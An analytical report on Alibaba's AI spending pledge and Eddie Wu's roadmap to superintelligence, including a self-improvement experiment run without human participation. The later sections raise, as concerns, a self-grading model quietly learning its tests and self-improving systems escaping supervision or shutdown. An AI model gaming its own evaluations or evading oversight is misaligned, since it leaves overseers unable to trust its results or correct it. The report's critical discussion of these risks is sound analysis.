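| September 2025 | 31.5 | −21.8 | 70.2 |
| December 2025 | 29.0 | 11.3 | 99.2 |
| March 2026 | about 26.7 | −17.3 | 125.9 |
| June 2026 | 67.7 | −44.7 | 193.6 |
| September 2026 | 50.5 | −34.5 | 244.0 |

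The two figures marked "about" are estimates for the March quarters, calculated by subtracting Alibaba's reported free cash flow from its reported operating cash flow. In five of the other six quarters, this method gives a result within 1 billion yuan of the reported capex, but for the December quarter of 2025 it is 4.3 billion yuan too low, so the estimates could be off by a few billion.

Counting from April 2025, Alibaba had spent about 244 billion yuan by the end of September 2026. That is 64 per cent of 380 billion in half of the three years. Counting from January 2025 gives 268 billion, or about 70 per cent, in 21 months. Both totals include capex that has nothing to do with AI or the cloud, but probably not much of it. In November 2025 Toby Xu, Alibaba's chief financial officer, said that the company had put about 120 billion yuan into AI and cloud infrastructure over the previous four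 quarters. Its whole capex in those quarters was about 126 billion, so some 95 per cent qualified. If that share has held, Alibaba has spent between 61 and 67 per cent of the pledge. (Xu's four quarters began in October 2024, before the announcement, so the 120 billion is not a measure of progress on the pledge.)

In the year from April 2025, Alibaba spent almost exactly the 127 billion yuan that an even yearly split of the pledge would require, and in the next six months it spent another 118 billion. If it kept spending at the rate of the September 2026 quarter, it would reach 380 billion around the middle of 2027, more than half a year early whichever of the possible start dates is used.

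Higher prices for chip components account for part of the September quarter's increase in capital spending, as they did in the June quarter. Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) also lists, among Alibaba's reasons, a faster expansion of computing power and extra general-purpose processors for the AI agents it expects customers to run. Because Alibaba made its pledge in yuan, higher component prices help it reach the total without adding any machines. A pledge in units of computing power would have been harder to meet and would have shown more clearly how far the company meant to go towards AGI.

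### Talk of a larger sum

Wu promised in September 2025 to add to the 380 billion yuan, and two months later he told analysts that the plan now looked a bit conservative and that he did not expect an AI bubble within three years, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies*. Quartr's *Alibaba Group (BABA) Q2 2026 earnings summary* is more conditional, reporting that spending might exceed 380 billion depending on supplies and demand. Neither account gives a new total. Capex fell below the quarterly average of 31.7 billion in the two quarters after Wu's remark, and Alibaba's accounts did not support his view until more than half a year after he spoke.

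On 16 November 2026 the United States announced new controls on chip exports, according to ifeng's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026). Three days later Wu told analysts that in the long run Alibaba might lower its goal of 20 gigawatts of data centres and that capex might fall somewhat, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. He also said that Alibaba's investment would be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028. Most of that period falls within the three years of the pledge, so a cut to the longer plan need not threaten the 380 billion. The risk is that Alibaba cannot buy enough chips. It expects to rely mainly on its subsidiary T-Head for new AI computing power after 2027, according to Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026), and T-Head would have to produce far more chips.

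### Paying for it

Alibaba could afford the pledge. At the end of 2024 it had 378.5 billion yuan more in cash than in debt, nearly the amount it pledged. It was also selling its supermarket chain, Sun Art, and its department stores, Intime, for up to 2.6 billion dollars. Xu told analysts on the February call that the cash gave the company confidence to invest more.

Alibaba's free cash flow has since turned negative. It fell from 156.2 billion yuan in the year to March 2024 to 73.9 billion the following year, a drop Alibaba attributed mainly to spending on cloud infrastructure. In the year to March 2026 it was minus 46.6 billion. Operating cash flow between April 2025 and September 2026 was about 115 billion yuan, less than half of the company's capital expenditure.

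Spending on instant delivery also reduced Alibaba's free cash flow. In 2025 the company began competing for this market by subsidizing meals and groceries that couriers bring within the hour. Its sales and marketing costs in the December quarter of 2025 were 29.3 billion yuan higher than a year earlier, an increase slightly larger than its entire capex for the quarter. Alibaba (2026) attributed that quarter's drop in free cash flow mainly to instant delivery. In the June quarter of 2026, Alibaba attributed a free cash outflow of 44.7 billion yuan mainly to cloud infrastructure. By September, lower delivery losses and advance payments from cloud customers were reducing the outflow, as 陈 reported.

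The company has covered the gap from savings and investors. Its cash and liquid investments fell from 597 billion yuan in March 2025 to 475 billion in June 2026, even after it raised about 32 billion from bonds that holders can exchange for shares. In August 2026 it sold new shares for 80 billion Hong Kong dollars, roughly 70 billion yuan, and said all of it would go into AI, mostly infrastructure. According to 饶, Wu expects cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028, after the three years of the pledge are over.

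Shareholders have become less patient. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares, which had jumped on Wu's talk of AGI, had lost about 43 per cent of their value in 2026 by the time the company reported its September quarter. ifeng's report on the results also describes weak shopping revenue and the new American rules, so AI spending does not fully explain the fall.

### What the money buys if AGI never comes

Alibaba can use a data centre full of AI chips to train a more powerful model, answer shoppers' questions on Taobao, run a bank's software or serve a competitor's model to paying customers. It can sell all of this capacity by the hour or by the token. On the February 2025 call, Wu said that 60 to 70 per cent of new demand for AI computing was for inference, or running finished models to answer requests, and that this demand had exploded since the Chinese New Year. He expected customers inside and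 outside Alibaba to use up the new capacity quickly.

Events have largely supported him. Cloud revenue rose from 31.7 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2024 to 61.0 billion in the September quarter of 2026, and the cloud unit's adjusted profit rose from 3.1 billion to 8.8 billion. The comparison is approximate because Alibaba has since moved T-Head into the same unit. More than 650 outside customers have used T-Head's Zhenwu chips through Alibaba Cloud, including internet companies, financial firms and self-driving car developers.

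Wu has said that an investment in AI computing should pay for itself within three years, and a rough estimate suggests this is plausible. Cloud revenue in the September quarter of 2026 was about 21 billion yuan higher than a year earlier, or 84 billion at a yearly rate. Alibaba had spent about 126 billion on capex in the four quarters before that year of growth. Three years of the extra revenue would come to about 250 billion, enough to cover the capex and leave a good deal for electricity, staff and other running costs. The estimate overstates the return in some ways, since some of the new revenue came from selling equipment outright and some from machines that Alibaba bought later. But it also leaves out the value of the computing power that went to Alibaba's own products without raising cloud revenue.

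Ordinary demand therefore explains much of the 380 billion yuan pledge, which is only weak evidence of when, or whether, Wu expected AGI.

Alibaba's bet on more intelligent models is clearer in the losses of its AI laboratories and Qwen applications, which totalled 24.4 billion yuan in the June and September quarters of 2026. Much of that went on developing models and running the Qwen app, and Alibaba could not recover that money through rentals if the models failed to improve.

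## September 2025: Eddie Wu's three stages to superintelligence

In February 2025 Eddie Wu called AGI Alibaba's first goal. On 24 September he told the Apsara Conference in Hangzhou that AGI was only a beginning. He said AI would reach superintelligence in three stages: learning from humans, assisting them, and surpassing them. He said it was now in the second stage. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) has the whole keynote in English, and Afra Wang's *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) has a condensed translation that differs from it in places.

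### AGI as a starting point

Wu defined AGI as an intelligent system with general cognitive abilities like a human's. Its purpose, he said, is to free people from 80 per cent of routine work so that they can create and explore. He defined ASI as intelligence that surpasses human cognition and can repeatedly improve itself. He expected it to produce "super scientists" and "super engineers" who would solve open problems in medicine, materials, energy and climate, and make interstellar travel possible.

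In February, Wu had said that AI would count as AGI once it could do more than 80 per cent of what humans can do. In September he used the same figure to describe a benefit, the share of routine work that people could hand over. This is a lower bar, because a system might take over that much routine work and still fail at everything unusual. Some press reports made the claim stronger. *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Investment, Sees AGI as Starting Point* (zhangxinyue, 2025) has Wu predicting that AGI could automate up to 80 per cent of existing jobs. Automating 80 per cent of jobs would put most people out of work, but an AI that did 80 per cent of everyone's routine tasks might eliminate few jobs, because most jobs also include other kinds of tasks.

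Wu said that achieving AGI "now appears inevitable", according to the Geopolitechs translation. Wang also quotes him as calling it "a certainty". 李 (2025), in *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争*, reported the Chinese phrase as 确定性事件, an event that is certain to happen. Wu cited several trends. In about three years, models had gone from high-school level to PhD level and had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People had taken up chatbots faster than any earlier technology, and token use was doubling every two to three months. The world had invested more than 400 billion dollars in AI in a year and would invest over 4 trillion in the next five years, and Wu thought this was bound to bring stronger models sooner.

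These trends are good evidence that models will keep improving, but weaker evidence that the improvement will extend to every ability in Wu's definition. Most of them measure money and use rather than intelligence, and his one measure of intelligence is unreliable. According to Alizila's *AliViews* (2024), Alibaba's official text of his keynote a year earlier, Wu said that models had already reached "a level comparable to Fields medalists" in mathematics. The Fields Medal goes to outstanding research mathematicians, while the Olympiad is a contest for school pupils. Wu's descriptions therefore imply that models got worse at mathematics between the two speeches, when they had become much better.

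Wu gave no date or range of years for AGI or ASI. Robin Li could have agreed that AGI was inevitable without giving up his forecast that it was more than ten years away.

### Learning from humans, then assisting them

Wu called the first stage the "emergence of intelligence". Over several decades the internet had put nearly all recorded human knowledge into digital form. Models trained on that text learned to hold a conversation, work out what a person wants, answer questions and reason through several steps. Alibaba's new example at the conference was Qwen3-Max, a model with more than a trillion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025). A "thinking" version, still in training, had scored 100 per cent on two sets of competition mathematics problems when it could use tools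 and extra computing power.

In the second stage, "autonomous action", a person sets a goal and the AI breaks it into steps, uses tools and acts on the digital and physical worlds. Wu said that tool use and coding make this possible. Tool use lets a model call a program or operate a device as well as write text. He compared it to the first tools that early humans made, which sped up their evolution. He said that the agents of 2025 mostly handled short, standardized tasks, and that longer, more complicated ones would depend on how well the model could program. An agent that writes and tests its own software could work like a team of engineers and "in theory solve infinitely complex problems". Wu considered better coding a necessary step towards AGI.

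This is the best-argued part of the speech, because Wu explains how each ability widens what an agent can do and admits how limited agents were at the time. His claim about infinitely complex problems goes too far. Code helps when somebody can state the problem, but many hard problems in a company arise because managers want different things.

A task's length alone makes it harder for an agent. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never notices its mistakes will finish a 100-step task without an error only about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent a step, it will do so about 90 per cent of the time. Agents' ability to take on long projects therefore depends on small gains in reliability and on catching their own mistakes, which is one good reason for Wu to mention testing along with coding.

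Wu gave no measure of progress through the second stage, although one existed. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a benchmark from the evaluation organization METR that rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. If Wu had set a target in those units, such as a month of an engineer's work by a certain year, listeners could have checked his progress along the roadmap.

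Wu also predicted that anyone would be able to create an agent by describing it in their own language, and that agents and robots might one day outnumber people. As they spread through factories, hospitals and offices, they would connect AI to most real-world situations and data. The third stage would develop from those connections.

### What the third stage needs

Wu called this stage "self-iteration" and said it rested on two things, access to raw data from the physical world and self-learning.

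Wu said AI had advanced fastest in writing, mathematics and coding because people created the knowledge in those fields and recorded it as text, so a model can study the original. In most other fields it has only people's second-hand written accounts of the world. His example was a car company's chief executive who plans next year's car using user surveys and long internal discussions about which features to add or keep. An AI that works from the same surveys has the same limits. Wu said that if it could read all of the vehicle's underlying data, it could design a far better car than the team could through discussion.

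The example is persuasive up to a point. Data from a car could show which controls drivers never touch, where the battery runs low and what breaks first, details that drivers often misremember in surveys. But the data comes only from existing cars and the people who bought them, so it can't show how drivers would take to a car that nobody has built, or why other buyers chose a different brand. To find that out, the company has to make something new and see what happens, and each attempt takes months or years.

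This matters because there is another explanation for AI's fast progress in mathematics and coding. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, so a model can try thousands of answers and learn from each. If quick, reliable checking was the main cause, then raw data from factories and cars will help less than Wu expects, since the physical world gives its answers slowly. (Writing, which no computer can mark so easily, fits Wu's explanation better.)

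Wu supported his point about raw data with a comparison to self-driving cars, which he had already used in 2024. Engineers once wrote hundreds of thousands of lines of code with rules for driving and still could not cover every situation. "End-to-end" systems learn directly from recordings instead, and Wu said in 2024 that they made cars drive better than most people. But the recordings were of humans driving, so these systems belong to the first of Wu's stages, learning from humans. They show only that examples can teach a machine better than written rules. A system that copies good drivers and never gets tired may well beat most drivers without discovering anything new about driving.

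The second requirement, self-learning, combines two different processes. Wu expected models to develop better successors, as engineers do, by building their own training infrastructure, improving their data pipelines and upgrading their architecture. He also expected each model to keep learning from experience while in use, with every interaction adjusting its parameters a little.

Silver and Sutton (2025) had already predicted, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that a new generation of agents would reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from experience instead of from human data. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, repeated the argument about two weeks before Wu's keynote, at a ceremony in Shanghai where Alibaba Cloud's founder, Wang Jian, also spoke. Sutton said that AI was approaching the limits of human data, but that the full power of experience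 would require continual learning and meta-learning (learning how to learn), "which we don't yet have", according to China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025).

Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, Zhou Jingren, took a similar view that week. He told 李 that getting models to learn and evolve by themselves was the main difficulty of the next stage and would need breakthroughs in architecture, algorithms and systems. A second article by 李 lists the problems Zhou had in mind, including managing a model's memory, combining different kinds of data and controlling energy use. Zhou treated self-learning as an unsolved research problem, whereas Wu said in his keynote that models grow stronger and gain the ability to improve themselves as AI enters more situations and takes in more data.

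### From better agents to superintelligence

Wu supported the earlier steps by arguing that tools and code make agents more useful, that useful agents spread, and that agents at work can collect data no one has written down. He then said that "countless cycles" of execution and feedback would turn AI into an early form of ASI, and that once humanity crossed this "singularity", technology would advance faster than anyone could imagine. He gave no reason for this last step beyond the number of cycles.

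Even many rounds of self-improvement may bring only limited progress if each adds less than the one before. Suppose the first round makes a model 10 points better on some scale, and every later round brings half the previous gain. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they never add up to more than 20 points. If each round brings nine tenths of the previous gain, the limit is 100 points. In general, a first gain g and a constant ratio r below 1 give a total of g/(1 − r), and the total grows without limit only if r is at least 1. Wu didn't discuss whether r would reach 1 in his third stage.

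*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the idea of self-improving AI to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than humans at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. The result would be an "intelligence explosion". Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet reply that diminishing returns or other basic limits would keep the process from running away.

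Computing power is one possible limit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats AI research as a product of two inputs, thinking and compute. Researchers think of experiments, and they need chips to run them. If the two inputs are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other, self-improvement will fizzle out once there are plenty of AI researchers and too few chips. A simple formula for complements shows how hard the limit can be. Let research output be

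R = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/L)

where C is compute and L is research labour, and set both to 1 at the start, so that R is also 1. Ten times the labour on the same chips raises output to about 1.8. An unlimited number of AI researchers would raise it only to 2. If AI labour can replace compute easily, for instance by designing experiments that need fewer chips, the limit disappears.

The tasks that AI can't do also limit how much it can speed up AI research. If AI did 80 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go five times as fast. It would not go any faster until AI took over more of the remaining tasks. Economists call this a Baumol effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this effect through two channels: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency, how much research AI gets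 from each unit of compute on the tasks it already does. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 per cent of simulated cases, which makes it the more likely bottleneck, but Wu's third stage is almost entirely about capability.

The same paper also notes that a version of the loop already operates, since AI companies report that AI has sped up their research. This partly supports Wu, who expected AI to contribute to its own improvement, but there is no agreed way to measure how strong the loop is.

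It also suggests that he may have the order wrong. Improving a model's training takes code, experiments and chips, not data from cars. Wu says AI already has the original data in coding, so self-improvement could speed up inside an AI lab before most factories had connected a single agent. Raw physical data would still matter afterwards, since even a system that was brilliant at designing models would need laboratory results to find new medicines or materials. Many of the benefits Wu promised from ASI therefore depend on this data, though ASI's first appearance does not.

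The order of the stages matters to Alibaba because a large cloud provider is well placed to build superintelligence if it grows out of agents that work for millions of customers. If it comes from automated research instead, the advantage goes to whoever has the best coding model and the most spare chips for experiments.

### The next operating system and the next computer

Wu then made two "judgments" about the computer industry. The first was that large models will be the next operating system. Most interfaces to the real world would connect to a model, which would coordinate users, software and computing power. In his comparison, natural language would be the programming language, agents would be the programs, and the context (the text a model has in front of it) would be the memory. MCP, a standard way of connecting models to tools, would act as the bus, which carries data between the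 parts of a computer. Another protocol, A2A, would let agents communicate as ordinary programs do through their programming interfaces.

Software has been expensive to write, so companies have written it only for valuable purposes. If people can get a program by describing it, they will want programs for much smaller needs, and Wu expected the number of potential developers to rise from tens of millions to hundreds of millions. In the full transcript he says that the model will "replace today's OS". gmt8press' *Wu Yongming* (2025) records the qualification that models would take over the position operating systems hold now without replacing Windows or Linux. In that version a laptop would still run Windows, but its owner would seldom deal with it directly.

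Wu gave this as the reason for keeping Qwen open, and he wanted it to be "the 'Android' of the AI era". Alibaba had released more than 300 open models by then, and outside developers had downloaded them over 600 million times and made more than 170,000 variants. Like Google with Android, Alibaba could give its models away and earn money from what people do with them. Many companies run open Qwen models on machines they rent from Alibaba Cloud, according to 李's second article, and the visible usage figures don't include these customers.

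The comparison with Android is weakest when it comes to keeping developers and customers. Developers have to rewrite much of an Android app for the iPhone, which keeps them and their customers on Android. A program that sends questions to Qwen in plain Chinese can send them to DeepSeek's model instead with little extra work. Wu had told analysts in February that the differences between companies' models were narrowing. An open model also runs on any company's servers, so a customer can use Qwen and pay a competing cloud provider.

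His second judgment was that the "super AI cloud" is the next computer. Everyone might have dozens or hundreds of agents working around the clock, and only huge data centres built around GPUs could run them. Wu said these platforms need so much energy, equipment and engineering that there may be only five or six in the world. Some reports stated this with more certainty. TechNode (2025) reported a prediction that only five to six platforms will dominate, and 李 reported that there will be only five or six.

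Wu did not explain the number, though high fixed costs tend to leave an industry with few companies. There could be more clouds if governments want their own for security reasons, or fewer if competition removes some. Alibaba's place among the survivors isn't certain either. Its pledge of 380 billion yuan over three years is nearly 18 billion dollars a year, while Wu's forecast of 4 trillion dollars over five years averages 800 billion a year. Alibaba would therefore account for about 2 per cent of the world's AI investment. At the faster pace of the September quarter of 2026, its share would still be under 4 per cent.

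Alibaba's strongest claim to be one of the last five or six platforms is its position in China. The research company Omdia put Alibaba's share of China's AI cloud market at 35.8 per cent in the first half of 2025, more than the next three companies combined, according to KrASIA. That market was worth only 22.3 billion yuan in those six months. If Alibaba is one of the last five or six, it may be because Chinese customers and officials want a Chinese platform, and the number of survivors would then depend on politics as well as scale. Baidu also has its own chips, cloud and large models, although 李 wrote that only Alibaba and Google did.

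Wu's two judgments are also in tension. He expected models to run on all kinds of devices, where they would remember their users and update themselves. He called today's practice of sending every request to a distant server as primitive as the mainframe era. But he also expected the cloud to generate the vast majority of AI's output. The more work phones and cars can do themselves, the fewer tokens Alibaba can sell. Wu said devices and the cloud would cooperate, but he did not say how they would divide the work.

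Neither judgment depends on superintelligence, and neither did the case for the 380 billion yuan pledge. The agents that would fill the data centres belong to the stage that Wu said had already begun. *Alibaba Cloud's Apsara Conference 2025* (2025), Alibaba Group's English summary of the conference for a general audience, includes the operating system, the global expansion and the plan to invest more than 380 billion yuan, but does not mention AGI or ASI.

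### Ten times the energy by 2032

Wu's plan for the 2030s gives only one date, for energy use. He said that by 2032 Alibaba Cloud's data centres worldwide would use ten times as much energy as in 2022, which he called the first year of the generative AI era. He described the plan as "saturation investment" that would help to bring about the era of ASI. He didn't say that ASI would arrive in 2032, though a reader could easily conclude that from KrASIA's report, which describes energy use growing to meet the arrival of that era.

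A tenfold rise in energy use over ten years means growth of about 26 per cent a year, or a doubling every three years. Wu had said in the same speech that token use was doubling every two to three months, which multiplies it by between 16 and 64 in a year. Growth that fast can't last long unless the energy needed for each token falls very quickly. Chips and models do become more efficient, so ten times the energy will support far more than ten times the computing. Still, the target suggests that Alibaba's planners expected demand to grow much more slowly than Wu's token figure implied.

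Energy is also an awkward measure of ambition. A company that has to use less efficient chips needs more electricity for the same work, so it would reach the target sooner while falling behind its competitors. Zhou recognized the problem and said the tenfold increase would require a leap in efficiency at the same time.

Outsiders could not check progress, because Wu gave no figure for energy use in 2022. A year later he set a 2032 target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026). If this is the same plan, the 2022 starting point was about 2 gigawatts. This estimate is rough, because capacity is the most power that data centres can draw at one moment, while energy use is what they consume over a year.

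### Optimism about coexistence

Near the end of the speech Wu asked how people would live with an intelligence greater than their own. "We are optimistic about the future," he said. He said programmers could already give a single instruction and have a working system the next morning, and he expected other work to go the same way. Every home, factory and company would have agents and robots working day and night, and each person might have the equivalent of 100 GPUs. He said ASI would multiply people's intellect as electricity had multiplied their physical strength, and ten hours of work might yield ten or a hundred times as much. If machines took over old tasks, he expected new demands to appear, as they had in the past.

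Wu's examples come from the second stage, in which he said AI pursues "human-defined goals". The programmer decides what to build, and the AI builds it. He did not repeat the phrase when he described the third stage, in which AI rewrites its own parameters and surpasses the people who used to direct it. He never explained who would choose that AI's goals or correct it if they were wrong, and the comparison with electricity doesn't settle this because electricity has no goals.

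Wu named no safety measures, such as tests that a self-improving model would have to pass, a point at which Alibaba would stop, a means of shutting a system down or a role for outside inspectors. One reason to want them is that if AI accelerates AI research, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, capabilities may outpace safety research, a company's own deliberation and society's ability to respond. Wu described the same speed-up as humanity pressing the accelerator, and presented it as good news.

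Alibaba cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and Wu hoped that future models would run on every kind of device and keep improving themselves there. Millions of copies of a self-improving system, each changing in a different way outside Alibaba's control, would be much harder to supervise than an open chatbot that cannot learn. Wu did not say whether Alibaba would go on releasing its models openly in the third stage.

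In Shanghai, Sutton had also called public fears of bias, lost jobs and human extinction exaggerated. He argued that AI agents could cooperate without a central plan, as people with different goals and abilities do in an economy. That argument is open to challenge, since people in an economy have roughly similar abilities, while a superintelligence would be more capable than any of them. Wu offered no comparable argument for why a more capable intelligence would cooperate.

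### The restatement at Wuzhen

On 7 November 2025 Wu spoke again, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. He began with a plan from August in which the State Council, China's cabinet, had set 2035 as the year by which AI should have moved the country's economy and society into a new "smart" phase. Wu said he was confident that China could do this. The 2035 date applied to the spread of AI through the economy, not to superintelligence.

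The three stages were now called the emergence of intelligence, AGI, and ASI. The September speech had left AGI's place in the sequence vague, but the new names put it in the second stage. Wu described that stage as the transition towards AGI and said that the industry was "at its very beginning". *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports on the speech and includes a transcript, which says that ASI "remains far in the future". In the report, Wu calls AGI "a present reality", but the transcript does not support this. He said that agents could already do many digital tasks and operate some devices.

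In September he had told developers that the path to ASI was becoming clearer. "Far in the future" sounds much more cautious, but the two statements are compatible because a clear path can still be long. The emphasis had changed with the occasion. The 380 billion yuan, the energy target and the singularity do not appear in the published transcript of the Wuzhen speech. Wu talked about "technological inclusivity" and the benefits of AI for older people, children and people with disabilities, and described a competition for public-interest projects that used open models. He again named no safety measure, though he ended by promising to help build an AI future that was "open, collaborative, secure, and inclusive".

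## 2026: Alibaba's roadmap one year later

The roadmap Eddie Wu presented in September 2025 had no measure of AI progress. At the next Apsara Conference, on 22 September 2026, he proposed measuring it by the total amount of thinking that machines do. He said machines did less than 3 per cent as much thinking as humanity and would one day do more than 1,000 times as much. He predicted that thinking would become a mass-produced commodity and that the world would enter an age of "machine intelligence". Superintelligence was still the goal, and according to 网易's *抛出20GW野心，阿里要铺一张“AI超级电网* (2026), Wu expected these changes to happen as it gradually arrived.

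### Three per cent and a thousand times

Wu's arithmetic is right. To go from 3 per cent of the human total to 1,000 times that total, machine thinking would have to grow about 33,000 times, which fits the "tens of thousands of times" in Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026). Machines would then do 1,000 of every 1,001 units of thinking, or 99.9 per cent, the share of cognitive work Wu said they would eventually handle. He also expected people to think more in future, so machine thinking would have to grow more than 33,000 times.

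The 3 per cent is much harder to check. TMTPost's *阿里的蒸汽机时代* (2026) points out that Alibaba has published no method for counting machine thinking, and treats the figure as an assumption about the size of the market. Different methods give very different answers. If people think at the speed of ordinary speech, 150 words a minute, for 16 hours a day, eight billion people would get through about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a day. Tencent's WorkBuddy alone uses over 100 trillion a day, about 7 per cent of that and more than twice Wu's figure for all machines. Its share would be far smaller if the count included only the tokens it writes and not those it rereads.

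Wu compared thinking with physical work, saying machines already do 99.9 per cent of the latter. Physical work is measured in joules, so that claim can at least be tested. The comparison weakens his February 2025 argument that AI might influence or replace the half of world GDP that goes to wages. If machines do nearly all physical work and employers still pay billions of people to do the rest, machines could do nearly all the thinking and still leave people a good deal of paid mental work.

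No report of the speech has Wu giving a date for the thousandfold figure. Growth of 33,000 times is about 15 doublings, which would take between two and a half and four years at the rate he quoted in 2025 of one doubling every two to three months. Alibaba's planned growth in electricity is much slower. If it ran about 2 gigawatts of data centres in 2022 and grows at a steady rate towards its target of 20 in 2032, it has about 5 now and will quadruple that by 2032. If the whole industry expanded at that pace, it would need about 8,000 times as much thinking from each gigawatt to reach Wu's figure by then.

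Some companies have made large gains of this kind. The insurer Ping An raised its daily token use from about 30 billion to over 300 billion in less than a year while nearly doubling its computing power, TMTPost reported, so it used about five times as many tokens per unit of computing power. The industry would have to repeat that gain every year for more than five years. Part of Ping An's gain may also have come from using machines that had stood idle.

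Wu admitted that today's products do not justify such forecasts. He compared AI coding with the electric lamps of 1882, when Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York that lit about 400 of them. Lamps did a job that people already did in other ways. The air conditioner did not arrive until 1902, and the computer until 1946. Wu said the products that will define machine intelligence do not exist yet, though he imagined a million agents studying a rare disease for a long time. He concluded that somebody had to build the power stations first, whatever inventions followed.

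TMTPost cites the economic historian Paul David's work on early electric factories. Owners replaced the central steam engine with one large motor, kept the old shafts and belts, and saw almost no rise in productivity. The gains came after small motors let them rearrange the whole factory. Companies that buy AI may take as long to reorganize, and Alibaba has to pay for its data centres in the meantime.

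### A month without people

Wu's new evidence for the roadmap was an experiment in recursive self-improvement. Researchers usually improve a model by looking for weaknesses in test results and users' complaints, preparing data to correct them, training the model once and releasing it. For the next version they start again by hand. Alibaba wants the model to do this work itself. According to 李信马 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, the model finds its shortcomings in real feedback, designs experiments, builds the data and evaluates the results, and each cycle prepares the next.

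Qwen3.8-Max did this for more than a month with what Alibaba called "zero participation" by people. It set up its own training process, built training data, designed experiments, found defects and completed 33 "effective" iterations. (The English press release omits "effective", a word that suggests some other rounds failed.) The updated model scored 45 on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis calculates by combining the results of several tests, up from 40 for the earlier version. IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026) calls this an improvement of 12.5 per cent, but an index has no natural zero, so it is better described as a gain of five points.

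Self-improvement may account for anywhere from none to all of those points. Alibaba credited the gain jointly to self-improvement and other techniques, including post-training, in which developers teach particular skills to a model that has already learned from a mass of text. TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026) reported that the 2 September update was post-trained for coding and office work. Self-improvement and post-training may also overlap, since the experiments the model ran on itself were probably post-training too.

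A technical report could settle the question. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max in August without a technical report or model card and did not disclose its training data or methods. IT168 refers readers to Alibaba's technical posts on several other models but to none on the self-improvement run. The most useful evidence would be a comparison in which Alibaba's engineers spent a month improving the same starting model with the same computing power.

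Scores after each round would be nearly as useful, because the total gain is a poor guide to what the next 33 rounds would add. Suppose self-improvement did produce all five points. If every round added the same amount, about 0.15 points, another 33 would add five more. If each round added nine tenths as much as the one before, the first added about half a point, and all rounds after the 33rd would together add less than 0.2. Equal gains would support Wu's belief that countless cycles lead to ASI, and shrinking gains would count against it.

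Alibaba has not specified which model ran the later rounds either. If the original Qwen3.8-Max ran all 33, it automated the work of a research team, which is valuable, but its gains in ability never fed back into the process. The improvement was fully recursive only if each better version ran the next round. The model may also have learned the tests. Robin Li complained in 2024 that developers train their models on the questions they expect, and a system that writes its own training data and grades its own results could do so without anyone noticing.

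Two other experiments are easier to interpret. In the first, Qwen3.8-Max adapted the software that runs a new model to an unfamiliar T-Head chip, and raised the number of tokens the chip could process by 96 per cent. In the second, it worked for more than 60 hours on a bus module, the part of a chip that carries data between the other parts. It started from a written specification and ran chip-design programs more than 10,000 times. The finished layout took up 42 per cent less area and, according to IT168, used 59.5 per cent less power. These gains depend on the starting points, and a first attempt at running software on an unfamiliar chip usually leaves a great deal to improve.

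Alibaba had reported similar work in August. According to The Decoder, the model cut an encryption circuit from 8,298 logic gates to 678 in roughly 500 iterations. In another test it made 45 submissions to a competition and finished ahead of 458 of 526 human teams. Alibaba also had it work on a software project for 16 days without help. These results are good evidence that the model can keep improving something for days or weeks when a computer can score each attempt quickly. A computer can also quickly score attempts at self-improvement, but this helps only if the scores measure what the model's developers want.

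People who are taken out of the loop lose the chance to notice problems. Zhejiang Daily's *云栖大会，看见AI“智以致用”* (2026) reported that Alibaba was already using self-improvement to train the next generation of Qwen. None of the accounts describes a test that each version had to pass before the next round, or a point at which engineers would have stopped the run. Wu did speak of values, but in connection with sound and images: he wanted AI to understand voices, expressions and movements so that it would fit human culture, taste and values.

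### Self-learning and data from the physical world

Wu's third stage depends on self-learning and on raw data from the physical world. In the September experiment, Qwen3.8-Max built a training process and its own data, which is early evidence for one part of self-learning, the ability of models to develop better successors. As far as Alibaba has disclosed, the model did not redesign its architecture. Alibaba says Qwen4's new architecture changes the attention mechanism, which determines how a model relates the parts of a text, and the way information passes through the model. It has not attributed either change to Qwen3.8-Max.

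The announcements don't show the other part, a model that keeps learning while people use it. Alibaba used feedback to train a new version and then released it, as developers did before, although the model now did more of the work between releases.

There is much less evidence on raw physical data. Alibaba's nearest product is HappyOyster 2.0 Preview, a "world model" that generates an environment that changes as a user acts in it. Alibaba said the new version follows physical laws better. With academic and industrial partners, it also launched Happyworld Arena, a platform for comparing such models in video generation, robotics and 3D reconstruction. But video shows what somebody chose to film, so a model trained on it still learns from human records rather than from raw data like the car data Wu had used as his example.

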